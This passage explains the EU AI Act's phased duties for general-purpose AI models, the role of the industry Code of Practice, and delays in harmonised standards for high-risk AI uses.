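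| Date | What happens to general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce them, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

Within Europe, this arrangement solves the problem of outsiders, since a company that rejects the Code must still obey the law. It also addresses part of the industry's complaint about speed, because experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend an act. But companies still write their own frameworks under the Code and set many of their own thresholds, so Alder and Birch could still set different limits.

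Harmonised standards are supposed to provide more detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap for general-purpose models until such a standard is available.

The standards have been slow to arrive, even for the better understood "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began only that October. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

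Industry representatives sit on the committees that write these standards, so government is not solely to blame for the delay. Agreement among many companies and countries takes time whoever is in charge. The Code arrived sooner because a small group of experts drafted it and let the companies set the hardest numbers.
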